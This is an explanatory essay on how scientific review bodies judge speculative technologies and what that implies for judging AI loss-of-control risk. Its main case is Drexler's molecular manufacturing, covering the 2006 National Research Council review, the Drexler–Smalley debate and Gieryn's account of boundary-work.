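# How scientific institutions judge speculative technologies, and what that implies for claims about AI risk

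## What an official review is asked to do when the technology does not exist

Governments regularly ask scientists to judge technologies that nobody has built. *A Matter of Size*, the National Research Council's 2006 review of the US federal nanotechnology programme, assessed molecular manufacturing, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by mechanically guiding chemical reactions with atomic precision. The committee of 23 wrote that the technical arguments for the idea used accepted scientific knowledge, and that nobody could yet reliably predict what such manufacturing systems would achieve. Both statements may well have been correct, but a legislator still had to work out whether together they justified funding the idea or worrying about it.

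An *official review* is an assessment by a body whose standing comes from a government, an academy or an international organisation. A *speculative technology* is one that people argue for from theory or extrapolation and that has no full working example. Governments now face the same difficulty of judging without a full example when they ask how seriously to take loss of control of artificial intelligence, meaning that an AI system acts on its own and people have no dependable way to steer it, limit it or shut it down. In both cases, one might suspect the reviewers of *respectability bias*, a tendency to favour, more than the evidence warrants, conclusions that protect the standing of a review's members or institution.

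### The proposal

Drexler starts from the idea that much of what people value in matter lies in its arrangement. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, a later edition of his 1986 book, Drexler (2023) observes that the atoms of soil, air and water would make ripe strawberries if arranged differently. Industry already rearranges atoms, but in bulk. A chemist mixes reagents and relies on random collisions. Living cells make finer structures, partly through self-assembly, in which molecules come together through random motion and mutual attraction. Drexler proposed a *molecular assembler*, a molecular-sized machine that would hold a reactive molecule and carry it to the exact spot where it should bond. Chemistry in which mechanical positioning determines where a reaction happens is called *mechanosynthesis*.

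If assemblers worked fast and almost without error, factories full of them could build large objects from atom-by-atom designs. In the popular version of the idea, these factories would make computers or whole buildings very cheaply. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, wrote in his foreword to Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that the new alternatives could lead toward wealth or poverty, health or sickness, peace or war.

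The best-known danger came from machines that could copy themselves. In 1986 Drexler warned of artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote this passage in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, in their account of the "gray goo problem". Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, later argued that factories without self-replicating parts would be simpler and more efficient, and he called the goo scenario an "obsolete distraction". He still thought advanced nanotechnology raised serious concerns, and a newspaper quoted him as ranking powerful non-replicating weapons well above goo. So a committee that met in 2005 to consider the dangers of molecular manufacturing first had to decide which version of the warning to judge.

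### Who asks and who answers

Several kinds of body produce official reviews. The US National Academy of Sciences is a private society of distinguished researchers that has advised the federal government under a charter from Congress since 1863. It organised the National Research Council in 1916, and in 2006 the Council ran studies for the Academy and the National Academy of Engineering. Federal agencies also have advisory committees, which Congress, the President or an agency sets up. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* notes that their legal definition excludes the Academy's committees. The US Congress also had its own Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, and in Britain select committees of members of Parliament hold inquiries and question witnesses.

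A National Academies study starts with a *statement of task*, the written question the committee has to answer. According to the Academies' *Our Study Process*, staff and board members negotiate the statement with the sponsor, usually a federal agency, and the governing board's executive committee can amend it or reject the study. After that, the sponsor has no control over the work.

Congress wrote the question for the 2006 review in a 2003 statute. According to the National Research Council's statement of task, the director of the National Nanotechnology Coordination Office had to commission the review, which would cover that office's own performance, among other things. This slightly awkward arrangement is ordinary practice. In January 2026, Congress told NASA to contract for a study of NASA's own recent decisions on facilities, budget and staff at one of its centres. Those decisions are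 the subject of the National Academies' *Assessment of the Technical and Scientific Capabilities at NASA Goddard*.

In 2003, Congress asked whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for manufacturing. Self-assembly relies on random motion, which Drexler proposed to replace with mechanical control. Industry already uses self-assembly, so the committee could have answered yes to the literal question and stopped there. It chose to take up the broader question as well.

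If no sponsor asks a question, it may go unanswered. Kearney (2026), in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*, lists recent work on AI in research, employment, biotechnology and cybersecurity, but none devoted to loss of control. That may reflect what sponsors wanted more than what the Academies think.

Staff then collect names for the committee, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves a provisional list. According to the National Academies' *Provide Comments on a Project*, the public then has 20 days to object. The U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences* bars an agency from using a committee's advice if the agency managed or controlled the committee. It also requires the Academy to do its best to keep out members with undisclosed conflicts of interest and to make the membership "fairly balanced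 as determined by the Academy", which leaves much of the judgment about balance to the Academy.

The Academies also distinguish a conflict of interest, which is usually financial, from a point of view, which they expect every member to have. Neither a chemist who has told students for twenty years that assemblers are nonsense nor one who admires Drexler has a conflict in this sense. A committee's judgment therefore depends largely on the mix of views among its members. The 2006 committee included people from outside chemistry. The National Research Council's list of members includes people from IBM, the Union of Concerned Scientists, the X Prize Foundation and a community church in Long Beach.

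Committees generally hear evidence in public and deliberate in private. They aim for a single text, though any member may publish a dissent. Outside experts (twelve in 2006) then criticise the draft, and the committee does not know who they are at that stage. Independent monitors decide whether the committee has dealt with the criticisms. The sponsor cannot suggest changes.

These rules protect a study fairly well against a sponsor who wants a particular answer, but less well against a prejudice that staff, members and reviewers all share. Two of the current rules could reinforce such a prejudice. The National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work* requires reviewers to check that a report answers its statement of task "without exceeding it", which discourages steps like the one the 2006 committee took. The Academies also decline work "for which an evidence base is insufficient",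 on the ground that it would undermine their credibility. That is sensible for an institution that depends on people trusting its advice, but read strictly, the rule excludes many speculative technologies, since they are speculative because the evidence is thin.

International panels work differently. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly appoints 40 members to independent int'l scientific panel* (2026). The Secretary-General proposed the list and the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In the debate, summarised in the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), Britain's representative urged the members to agree on and publish rules for handling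 differences of opinion. The panel first met in March 2026 and produced its first assessment in three months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) reflects "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, gives more power to its writers. Nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts of the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the writers had full discretion over the content, and the chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, took ultimate responsibility. A chair with that authority can keep a finding that a committee would have removed to reach agreement, but one person's leanings can also have more influence on the report. Bengio also co-chairs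 the UN panel, and two of its other members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the Safety Report, so agreement between the two documents does not count as two independent opinions.

### Four questions inside "feasible"

Someone who asks whether a speculative technology is feasible may want to know any of four things:

1. Is it physically possible? Do the known laws of nature allow the thing to exist and to work?
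2. Can anyone build it? Is there a route from present tools to the finished thing?
3. When?
4. How much would it matter?

These questions can easily have different answers. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket in 1903, and the first satellite reached orbit in 1957. A careful reviewer in 1903 could have checked the mechanics and concluded that space travel was physically possible. The same reviewer could have said little about engines and would have had no basis for predicting a date. Drexler made a similar distinction about runaway replicators. The press release *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) describes them as possible under the laws of physics, which leaves open whether anyone has the tools to make one.

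Problems arise when people mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. "Too early to predict" is about the route or the date. A busy official may take it to mean "unlikely", and then "unimportant", although a technology with no known date can matter a great deal. Advocates benefit from the opposite mistake when they show that no physical law forbids a technology and let the audience imagine that it is coming soon. The questions also require different expertise. Chemists and physicists can judge whether a molecular machine would hold together, but that gives them no special skill at forecasting, or at estimating what cheap atomically precise weapons would do to the balance of power.

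### What the two errors cost

Reviewers can make a *false dismissal*, by rejecting or neglecting a correct claim, or a *false alarm*, by endorsing an incorrect claim of danger or promise. How much evidence a claim needs before anyone should act on it depends on how harmful each error would be.

Suppose reviewers give a warning a 2% chance of being true. If it is true and nobody acts, the loss is 1,000 units. A precaution would prevent that loss entirely but would itself cause a loss of 5 units.

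| | Warning true (2%) | Warning false (98%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |

The precaution is the better choice, even though the warning is almost certainly wrong. In general, a precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds *C*/*L*, which here is 0.5%. If the precaution cost 50, the threshold would rise to 5%. If it cost 5 but had only a one-in-five chance of preventing the loss, the threshold would be 5/(0.2 × 1,000), or 2.5%. In either case, a 2% warning would no longer justify the precaution.

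For a hundred unrelated warnings of the original kind, precautions would cost 500 in total and prevent an average of two losses, worth 2,000. The precautions are worth taking as a group, but they look wasteful because about 98 of them turn out to have been unnecessary. A panel that wanted a reputation for being right would do better to dismiss all hundred warnings, since it would be right about 98 times. In this way, concern for their reputation can lead reviewers away from useful advice without anyone being dishonest.

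This result depends on the 2% estimate, however. Anyone can write down an enormous loss, and a small probability for an unprecedented event is often little more than a guess. If the true figure were 0.1%, the same hundred precautions would still cost 500 but would save only 100. A precaution may also delay something valuable, and *C* should include the loss from that delay. For molecular manufacturing, if the promise was real, that loss could have been the largest part of *C*.

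Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel uses the same phrase in its executive summary but mentions only the danger of acting too late. Scientists can estimate the probability of harm, but a government has to decide how much its society will give up to guard against it. Reviewers who write only that a claim is "credible" or "not credible" have chosen a threshold for the government without stating it.

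### What would count as bias

Most speculative claims fail, so an unbiased panel will reject most of them, and a cautious verdict is not evidence of respectability bias. A single false dismissal is also weak evidence, because reviewers who honestly give fifty claims a 2% chance each should expect one of them to come true. The bias can also favour endorsement. In a field whose leading figures are worried, or whose funding depends on great promise, endorsing the worry or the promise may be the safe choice for a reviewer's reputation.

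Better evidence would be a double standard, in which reviewers demand experiments from an outsider but accept extrapolation from a colleague. A summary that dismisses an argument conceded in the review's own analysis would also count. So would a record, over many cases, showing that claims panels called very unlikely came true much more often than the panels' wording implied.

Several kinds of research bear on this. Statements of task, membership lists and the reviews themselves show what a panel was given and what it wrote, but seldom why it wrote it. Sociologists have studied how scientists publicly separate science from what they call non-science, which Thomas Gieryn named *boundary-work*. These studies can reveal a motive for exclusion, though a scientist with a motive may still be right about the chemistry. Experiments can isolate a cause by sending reviewers the same work under a famous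 name and an obscure one, but they mostly concern papers and grant proposals, which are smaller and more familiar than a technology that does not exist. Comparisons of past assessments with later events test accuracy directly, but they over-represent claims that have since been settled, and people remember the spectacular misses. Surveys and field studies of AI researchers can show how opinion about AI risk divides and what people feel free to say in public, but not which side is right.

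## The technical arguments and experiments on molecular assemblers

To judge whether reviewers treated molecular manufacturing fairly, we need to know how good the case for it was. Drexler first presented it in a four-page paper in 1981. He named the machines assemblers and introduced them to a popular audience in *Engines of Creation* (1986), then worked through the physics in a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). The proposal changed over those years, which is one reason supporters and critics have often argued about different machines.

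### From proteins to factories

Molecular machines already exist in living cells. In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) matched the parts of ordinary machinery with natural counterparts. Microtubules serve as struts, a bacterium's flagellum has a reversible rotary motor, and the ribosome builds proteins by following genetic instructions. The ribosome self-assembles from more than 50 different proteins, even outside a cell. So no law of nature forbids machines that build to a molecular plan.

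Drexler then proposed designing new proteins as machine parts. Chemists in 1981 could not predict how a natural protein would fold, but he argued that engineers have an easier job than scientists because they need only some proteins that fold predictably, not an understanding of all of them. A chain of 1,000 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰⁰ sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from. That number doesn't help anyone find a good sequence. For that, Drexler relied on known features of protein chemistry, such as well-placed charges and cross-links.

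Protein machines could hold molecules in position while they reacted. A chemist who wants to change one of many similar bonds in a large molecule has to find conditions that favour that bond, whereas a machine could select it by location. But proteins generally need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler wanted the protein machines to build a second generation of machines from compact, strongly bonded materials. These later machines could work at low pressure or extreme temperatures and use very reactive molecules.

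One objection is that evolution would have found such machines if they worked. Drexler replied that, by the same reasoning, bone would be a better structural material than graphite composite, and wheels would be useless. Evolution reaches only designs that small steps lead to. This answers the objection well, but it is not evidence that the machines would work. Ribosomes support the protein stages of the plan much better than the last stage, since they are not dry, rigid machines that build other dry, rigid machines. The British physicist Richard Jones, one of the best-informed critics, accepts natural machinery as proof that a powerful nanotechnology is possible. But he stresses that machines in water work under very different physics from hard metal tools, according to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*. Drexler co-founded the institute,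 which promotes molecular manufacturing.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler wrote that assemblers would "bond atoms together in virtually any stable pattern", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing*. Some critics took this to promise a universal machine. Drexler later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal did not include one, and the 1986 book also said that assemblers could not build everything that could exist. The range of products still matters a great deal to the argument, because a machine that could make only two or three materials would be useful to chemists but would hardly transform industry.

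*Nanosystems* goes from thermal vibration, errors and friction to bearings, motors, computers and factories. Much of the chemistry concerns diamond and similar stiff solids. The last chapter works backwards from a finished factory, through simpler machines in solution, to parts that chemists might make with existing methods.

In a typical proposed reaction, the tool is a reactive group at the end of a larger, rigid handle. An arm or conveyor moves the handle so that the group meets its target at a chosen place and angle. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* describes one such reaction, which S. P. Walch and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated in 1998 with standard quantum chemistry. The tool inserts a carbon atom into a bonded pair of carbons on a diamond surface. It then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks one part of the double bond between the atom and the tool, and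 pulls away to break the rest, leaving the atom on the surface. The insertion has no energy barrier in the calculation, which gave supporters a specific reaction to cite, at least on paper.

### How often would an arm miss?

Heat makes everything vibrate, including an arm under perfect control. If the arm resists displacement like a spring, the typical spread of its tip around the intended position is

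σ = √(*kT*/*s*)

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the absolute temperature and *s* is the stiffness. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, uses the same relation. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ comes to about 0.02 nanometres.

Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.154 nanometres apart, more than seven times that spread. If the vibration follows a bell curve, the tip will be off by a bond length or more along a given direction in only about one snapshot in 27 trillion. A stiffness of 10 is also modest for a diamond arm, since a single carbon–carbon bond has a stretching stiffness of about 440.

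The result is sensitive to the assumptions. If being off by half a bond length is enough to spoil a reaction, the same arm would be out of place in about one snapshot in 6,500, and it would have to be four times as stiff to get back to one in 27 trillion. A soft arm with a stiffness of 1 would be off by a full bond length in about one snapshot in 60. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle accordingly treat thermal noise as a significant constraint on design and ask for stiffness in every part between the tool and the workpiece. A snapshot with the tip out of place also isn't quite the same as a failed reaction, because the error rate depends on how fast the right and wrong bonds form while the tip is moving.

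If each step fails independently with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the product, a product that takes *N* steps comes out perfect with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Even if errors are rare, this probability approaches zero as the number of steps grows.

| Number of steps | Perfect products if one step in a million fails | Perfect products if one step in a billion fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% |
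| 10 million | 0.0045% | 99% |

If one step in a million fails, a factory would have to make about 22,000 copies of the ten-million-step product, on average, to get one perfect copy. Ten million steps would also make only a diamond cube less than 40 nanometres wide, if each step adds one carbon atom.

In his 1981 paper, Drexler proposed two remedies. The maker can reject faulty parts before assembling them, and can design products that work despite some faults. Rejecting parts helps greatly. Instead of building the ten-million-step object all at once, the maker could build blocks of a million steps and test each one. About 37% would pass, so making ten good blocks would take about 27 attempts. This assumes that the test finds every fault and that joining the blocks adds no new ones.

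Cells also correct errors as they work. Drexler noted that some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10¹¹ units. With correction, the final error rate is roughly the original rate multiplied by the share of errors that inspection misses. If inspection missed one error in a thousand, a failure rate of one in a million would fall to one in a billion, which would move a product from the middle column of the table to the right-hand one. A cell can cut out a wrong unit of DNA and try again, but a carbon atom firmly bonded to the wrong place on a diamond may be much harder to remove.

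*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reports that Drexler calculated an error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ for a later design, a robot-like arm. At that rate, a product that takes a trillion steps to build would be perfect 99.9% of the time. However, the figure assumes a clean vacuum, a very stiff arm and reactions that reliably go the intended way once the molecules are in place. Thermal vibration alone does not rule out molecular manufacturing, but the real value of *p* depends on the chemistry, so these calculations cannot determine it.

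Open Philanthropy lists figures from *Nanosystems*, including a rate of more than a million operations per second. At a million per second, one arm would need about 1.6 million years to place the atoms in a milligram of diamond, so a practical factory would need vast numbers of arms, and probably machines that make more machines. The chemist Martin Moskovits questioned whether anyone could build large objects this way in a reasonable time. In Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*, supporters replied that ribosomes evidently do. Ribosomes show that huge numbers of tiny builders can produce something as large as a whale, but not that an artificial factory could supply and coordinate its builders equally well.

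### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. He thought assemblers were impossible. *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, his 2001 article in Scientific American, stated in its subtitle that they would "never" arrive.

Finney (2001), in *Re: SciAm: nano and cryonics*, copied Smalley's main argument against assemblers to a mailing list. An atom's bonds depend on the exact positions of all the atoms around it, so Smalley reasoned that an assembler placing one atom would also have to control its neighbours, with a separate manipulator for each. The manipulators are themselves made of atoms and would not fit in the reaction region, which is about a nanometre across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also described a "sticky fingers" problem, in which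 an atom would cling to the manipulator that carried it and the machine often could not release it in the right spot.

Drexler answered in an open letter, the first of four that Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* on 1 December 2003. Drexler wrote that no one had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to one another. Enzymes and ribosomes also do precise chemistry without fingers. This was a strong answer to the fat fingers objection but a weaker one to the sticky fingers objection, because any tool that carries a molecule still has to let go of it. The twist and pull in Walch and Merkle's calculation solve that problem for one reaction, but every other reaction would need its own solution.

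Smalley replied that larger building blocks contain more atoms, so an assembler would need even more fingers to control them. He agreed that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said the machine would then need water. Living things make a wide variety of products in water, he argued, but they cannot make steel, copper, aluminium or a crystal of silicon. He asked what other liquid the assembler might use, and what would replace the many ways water helps enzymes keep their shape. He also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect a damaged one.

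In his second letter, Drexler described a factory with no enzymes, living cells or roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring the reactants together, as solvents and random motion do in a flask. Chemical groups placed around the reaction site could reproduce some of the effects of a solvent. Keeping molecules apart until they were needed would prevent most unwanted reactions, and holding them together would give them many chances to react correctly. If a setup still gave the wrong product, the designer would have to change the conditions or choose a different target. Drexler relied on computers and redundancy to handle errors and broken parts, as in other complex machines.

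Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, because many atoms have to move together along a particular path and a robot arm controls only a few directions of movement. Drexler had given him no good reason to think that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He believed that precise control needed an enzyme-like tool, and that any such tool needed a liquid.

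Drexler and Smalley agreed that it was impossible to give each atom its own finger, and that the atoms surrounding a reaction could help to steer it. They disagreed about how many reactions an arm could control reliably, a question that experiments and calculations could have helped to settle. Drexler asserted that the variety of ordinary chemistry would carry over to reactions controlled by an arm. He named no particular reaction in his letters, although a picture printed with them showed the carbon-placing one. Smalley did not identify any proposed reaction that would fail.

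Elsewhere in their letters, Smalley and Drexler did not answer each other's arguments. Smalley kept asking how a self-replicating robot would work, and Drexler responded by describing the plan of a factory. When Smalley asked about solvents and materials, much of Drexler's reply concerned engineering. Smalley finally took the lack of a working strategy to mean that Drexler implicitly agreed with him, which does not follow.

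Smalley was also wrong to say that enzymes need water. The Foresight Institute pointed out that A. Zaks and A. M. Klibanov had reported in 1984 that many enzymes work in organic solvents containing no water, and that some can act on vapours. But the correction helped Drexler less than his supporters supposed, since an enzyme that works in a dry solvent still doesn't make diamond. Drexler's 1981 paper had accepted that water would limit protein machines, which was why he proposed a second generation of machines. Smalley's best question was how anyone would get from the first generation to the second.

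Smalley's argument about controlling many atoms at once convinced few people who had thought about reaction theory. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, Jones observes that molecules in an ordinary flask have just as many possible paths and nothing to guide them. They usually follow the right one because the energies of the possible arrangements form a landscape, in which a valley leads from the starting molecules over a pass to the product. Fixing a molecule to a surface reduces the number of possible movements, which should make the right path easier to find. Jones concludes that if Smalley's argument were sound, conventional chemistry would be impossible too.

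Jones is right about that, but an ordinary chemist can accept a reasonable yield and throw away the by-products. A molecular factory cannot tolerate even one wrong reaction in ten thousand steps unless it can find and repair the damage. Smalley's claim is therefore much more plausible as a doubt about whether such a factory would be reliable than as a proof that it is impossible.

### Surfaces, friction and the route

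Jones raised better objections of his own in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. He concentrates on whether the machine parts would survive and work together, and suggests research that could answer each question.

His first objection concerns the surfaces of the parts. Designers had drawn gears and bearings as small, oddly shaped pieces of diamond-like material, often with strained bonds. However, clean surfaces rarely keep the structure that a simple model predicts, and the outer layers of some small diamond clusters turn into something like graphite. Supporters can partly answer this with adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice with hydrogen on its outside bonds. It can melt at 270°C and crystallise again without turning into graphite. But adamantane is compact and unstrained, unlike many of the proposed parts.

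A commenter on *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, another post on Jones's site, thought Drexler was wise to concentrate on diamond. Hydrogen-covered diamond is one of the few materials whose surface has no loose bonds and lets a machine work on one site at a time. The commenter also complained that *Nanosystems* gave too little detail even about diamond. If suitable surfaces are that rare, Smalley may have been right that the list of workable reactions is short.

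Jones accepts Drexler's method of calculating the effects of heat, and that an arm's tip could vibrate by less than the width of an atom, but he doubts that this is enough. In a real machine, the gears, shafts and supports would all vibrate at once, whereas simulations had held some points artificially still. Scanning probe microscopes, which sense a surface with a very sharp tip, already work with atomic precision at room temperature, which is good evidence that vibration doesn't prevent precise positioning. But the tip belongs to an instrument far larger than any molecular arm, so its precision doesn't establish how well a machine made entirely of small parts would perform.

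Friction may be a more serious problem. Supporters expected very little of it between clean, atomically perfect surfaces. Jones agrees that clean diamond slides easily by everyday standards, but he points out that the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* are much too low where they can be compared with detailed simulations, such as one by Harrison and colleagues from 1992. A factory with enormous internal surfaces, running at high power, could then heat up enough to damage strained parts. The Foresight Institute wrote that no one had suggested any flaws in Drexler's analysis, but Jones had suggested at least this one.

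*Nanosystems* describes the motor only in outline. Electric charge would have to jump across tiny gaps in it, and the current changes exponentially with gap width, so small vibrations would affect it greatly. The factory would also need an extremely good vacuum while taking in raw materials and delivering products. Natural pumps can select one kind of ion over another, but they are flexible and sometimes move the wrong one, while a factory might have to exclude water and oxygen almost perfectly. One of Jones's readers suggested purifying the raw materials beforehand. That would reduce contamination from the raw materials, but water and oxygen could still get in where the products leave.

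Supporters disagreed about the route to molecular assemblers. Freitas wanted to develop scanning probe microscopes until they could build diamond directly. Drexler preferred to start with soft machines in water and move to hard, dry ones. Jones could not see how to make that move, because the two kinds of machine need incompatible surroundings and follow different design principles. *Nanosystems* divides the change into stages, but Jones wanted a proposal concrete enough to test.

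When Jones was in effect asked to referee a $50 million programme, he wrote that he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the researchers back in two years. This seems a sensible response to an idea that might work but still has large gaps. A few years later, Jones (2011) observed in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that the details of Drexler's technical writings had "largely been left unexamined". If so, the shortage of published refutations is weak evidence for the design, because few people had tried to refute it.

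### What laboratories have done

In 1989 Don Eigler spelled "IBM" in individual atoms with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which senses a surface through a tiny electric current. Jones calls this a marvellous technical feat but says it proved difficult to build on. Arranging atoms on a cold surface also falls well short of mechanosynthesis, which must form strong bonds.

In 1994, Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois came closer to chemistry by using electrons from a microscope tip to remove hydrogen from chosen parts of a silicon surface, leaving reactive patterns about a nanometre wide. The tip's position determined where the bonds broke, but electrons broke them rather than mechanical force.

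In 2000 Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry out every step of a reaction between two molecules of iodobenzene. They prepared the molecules, pushed the fragments together and joined them into one molecule of biphenyl. Jones thought this was exactly the sort of reaction that Smalley's argument would have ruled out. The experiment is impressive evidence that a tip can control a reaction between two chosen molecules. But it took place at 20 kelvin, or about −253°C, and besides pushing the fragments together, the researchers had to add and remove electrons to change their chemical state.

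In 2003, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan moved single silicon atoms without using electric current. With the tip of an atomic force microscope, they pulled a selected atom out of a silicon surface by mechanical contact and put an atom back into a vacancy. This contradicts the broad claim that mechanical movement cannot make and break strong bonds at a chosen place, though moving one atom is far simpler than building a diamond gear.

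Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, criticised one of Freitas's proposals in detail and later won British public funding to test some of the calculated diamond reactions. In 2011 his group reported using a microscope tip to flip pairs of silicon atoms between two positions by force alone. This showed fine mechanical control over existing bonds, but the experiment used silicon rather than diamond and did not build anything. None of these experiments measured a failure rate close to one in a million over a long series of different reactions.

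Protein design has gone much better. Drexler's 1981 argument that engineers could design proteins without understanding every natural one has held up well, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. In *Computational design of mechanically coupled axle-rotor protein assemblies*, Courbet, Hansen and colleagues (2022) designed protein axles and rotors from scratch and found that they assembled as intended in the test tube and in living cells. These are machine parts of the kind Drexler described in 1981, but they are soft, assemble themselves, and do not position reactive molecules to make new materials.

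DNA can also position molecules. *Using a DNA scaffold to place molecules with Bohr's radius resolution* (2015) describes a hinge, built by Funke and Dietz, that held two molecules at a distance adjustable in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, less than a third of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. However, a hinge can have a precise average setting and still swing back and forth by more than one step. An assembler has to limit that movement at the moment of the reaction.

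Chemists have borrowed the word "assembler" from Drexler. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* cites his definition but applies the term to a system that makes chain-like molecules. Its introduction describes molecular machines as practically still at the proof-of-concept stage. The shared name does not mean that anyone has built Drexler's machine. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, researchers have had little success in producing the hard machines he originally envisaged, while biology is full of soft ones.

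The arguments that assemblers are physically impossible have therefore held up poorly, but the promised engineering has not yet been achieved. Microscope tips can break and make chosen bonds, and designed proteins can form moving parts. The experiments described here do not include a stiff molecular arm, a long run of reliable reactions, or a molecular factory that builds another. Few well-funded groups have attempted these, so their absence is not strong evidence against the idea. Supporters have sometimes treated a consistent design as if it were nearly a demonstration. *Is the Revolution Real?* says that molecular manufacturing needs no scientific breakthroughs, whereas *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, also by supporters, says that a great many technical challenges must be overcome even to demonstrate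 feasibility. At a workshop described by Foresight Institute (2023), researchers and funders were still choosing among basic designs, including a molecular 3D printer, "molecular legos" and combinations of self-assembly with mechanical positioning.

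## Boundary-work and the studies that applied it to nanotechnology

In 2003 the main technical questions about assemblers were still open. But prominent chemists were publicly calling the idea a fantasy, and Drexler's circle received no money from the US government's large nanotechnology programme. Several scholars have tried to explain how this happened without first deciding who was right about the chemistry. The best-known accounts rely on Gieryn's idea of boundary-work.

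### Where scientists draw the line

Philosophers had long looked for a feature that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper, for example, proposed that a theory is scientific only if observations could refute it. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, instead asked how people draw the line in everyday life. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Because jobs, money and authority depend on such decisions, scientists who speak in public have a reason to emphasise features of science that their rivals seem to lack.

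The Victorian physicist John Tyndall defended science against two rivals, the clergy and engineers. The clergy held national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and kept science out of some universities. Tyndall answered them by arguing that science was useful and rested on observation. Engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs with little apparent help from scientists, so to distinguish science from engineering he argued that it was theoretical and no more needed a practical use than Homer's *Iliad* did. He needed more than usefulness to justify public money, because the prime minister, William Gladstone, often argued that industrialists would pay for profitable research themselves.

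Both of Tyndall's descriptions were true, because science is both practical and theoretical, and he used whichever suited the opponent. This didn't always work. He advised the Board of Trade on lighthouses for sixteen years, but the Board followed its engineers instead. British science gained money and independence in the decades after his death, but Gieryn can only suggest that such arguments helped.

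His second case is closer to a dispute over a speculative claim. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs for traits such as benevolence or combativeness, that a larger organ means a stronger trait, and that an expert can feel the differences as bumps on the skull. Their leading advocate in Edinburgh in the early 1800s was George Combe, who had a popular reputation as a scientist. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude him from science and accused him of putting a religious and political mission ahead of the search for knowledge. His critics also said his theory was too vague to test.

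The philosopher William Hamilton tested part of phrenology. Combe believed that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton's experiments showed the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's measurements did not matter because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. He also rejected experts as judges, since most of them had already expressed contempt for phrenology, and told his audiences to check it by their own observations. Hamilton challenged him to find one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology.

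The anatomists won. The university refused Combe its chair of logic, the Edinburgh School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. The anatomists had much to gain from this, since phrenologists were claiming to have the only complete science of man, but they were also right that bumps on the skull do not reveal character. Combe's complaint that his judges were prejudiced was reasonable, but it did not make his theory true. Physiological psychologists later took over some phrenological ideas without admitting Combe to their profession. The idea that different parts of the brain do different work has lasted, so rejecting all of phrenology would have been too sweeping, even though its claim about skulls was false.

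Gieryn's last case is an official review of the danger from open scientific communication. In 1982, Reagan administration officials feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from American research, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering conference. The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel from science, industry and government to study the danger. The panel recommended leaving nearly all scientific communication unrestricted.

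The panel separated basic research from its applications. It argued that universities produced knowledge about nature rather than instructions for building hardware, so the leaks must come mainly from equipment sales, espionage and illegal trade. But when the panel discussed funding, it linked basic research to its applications. It credited American science for the country's technological leadership, complained that federal funding for universities had levelled off about fifteen years earlier, and observed that the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant in many fields.

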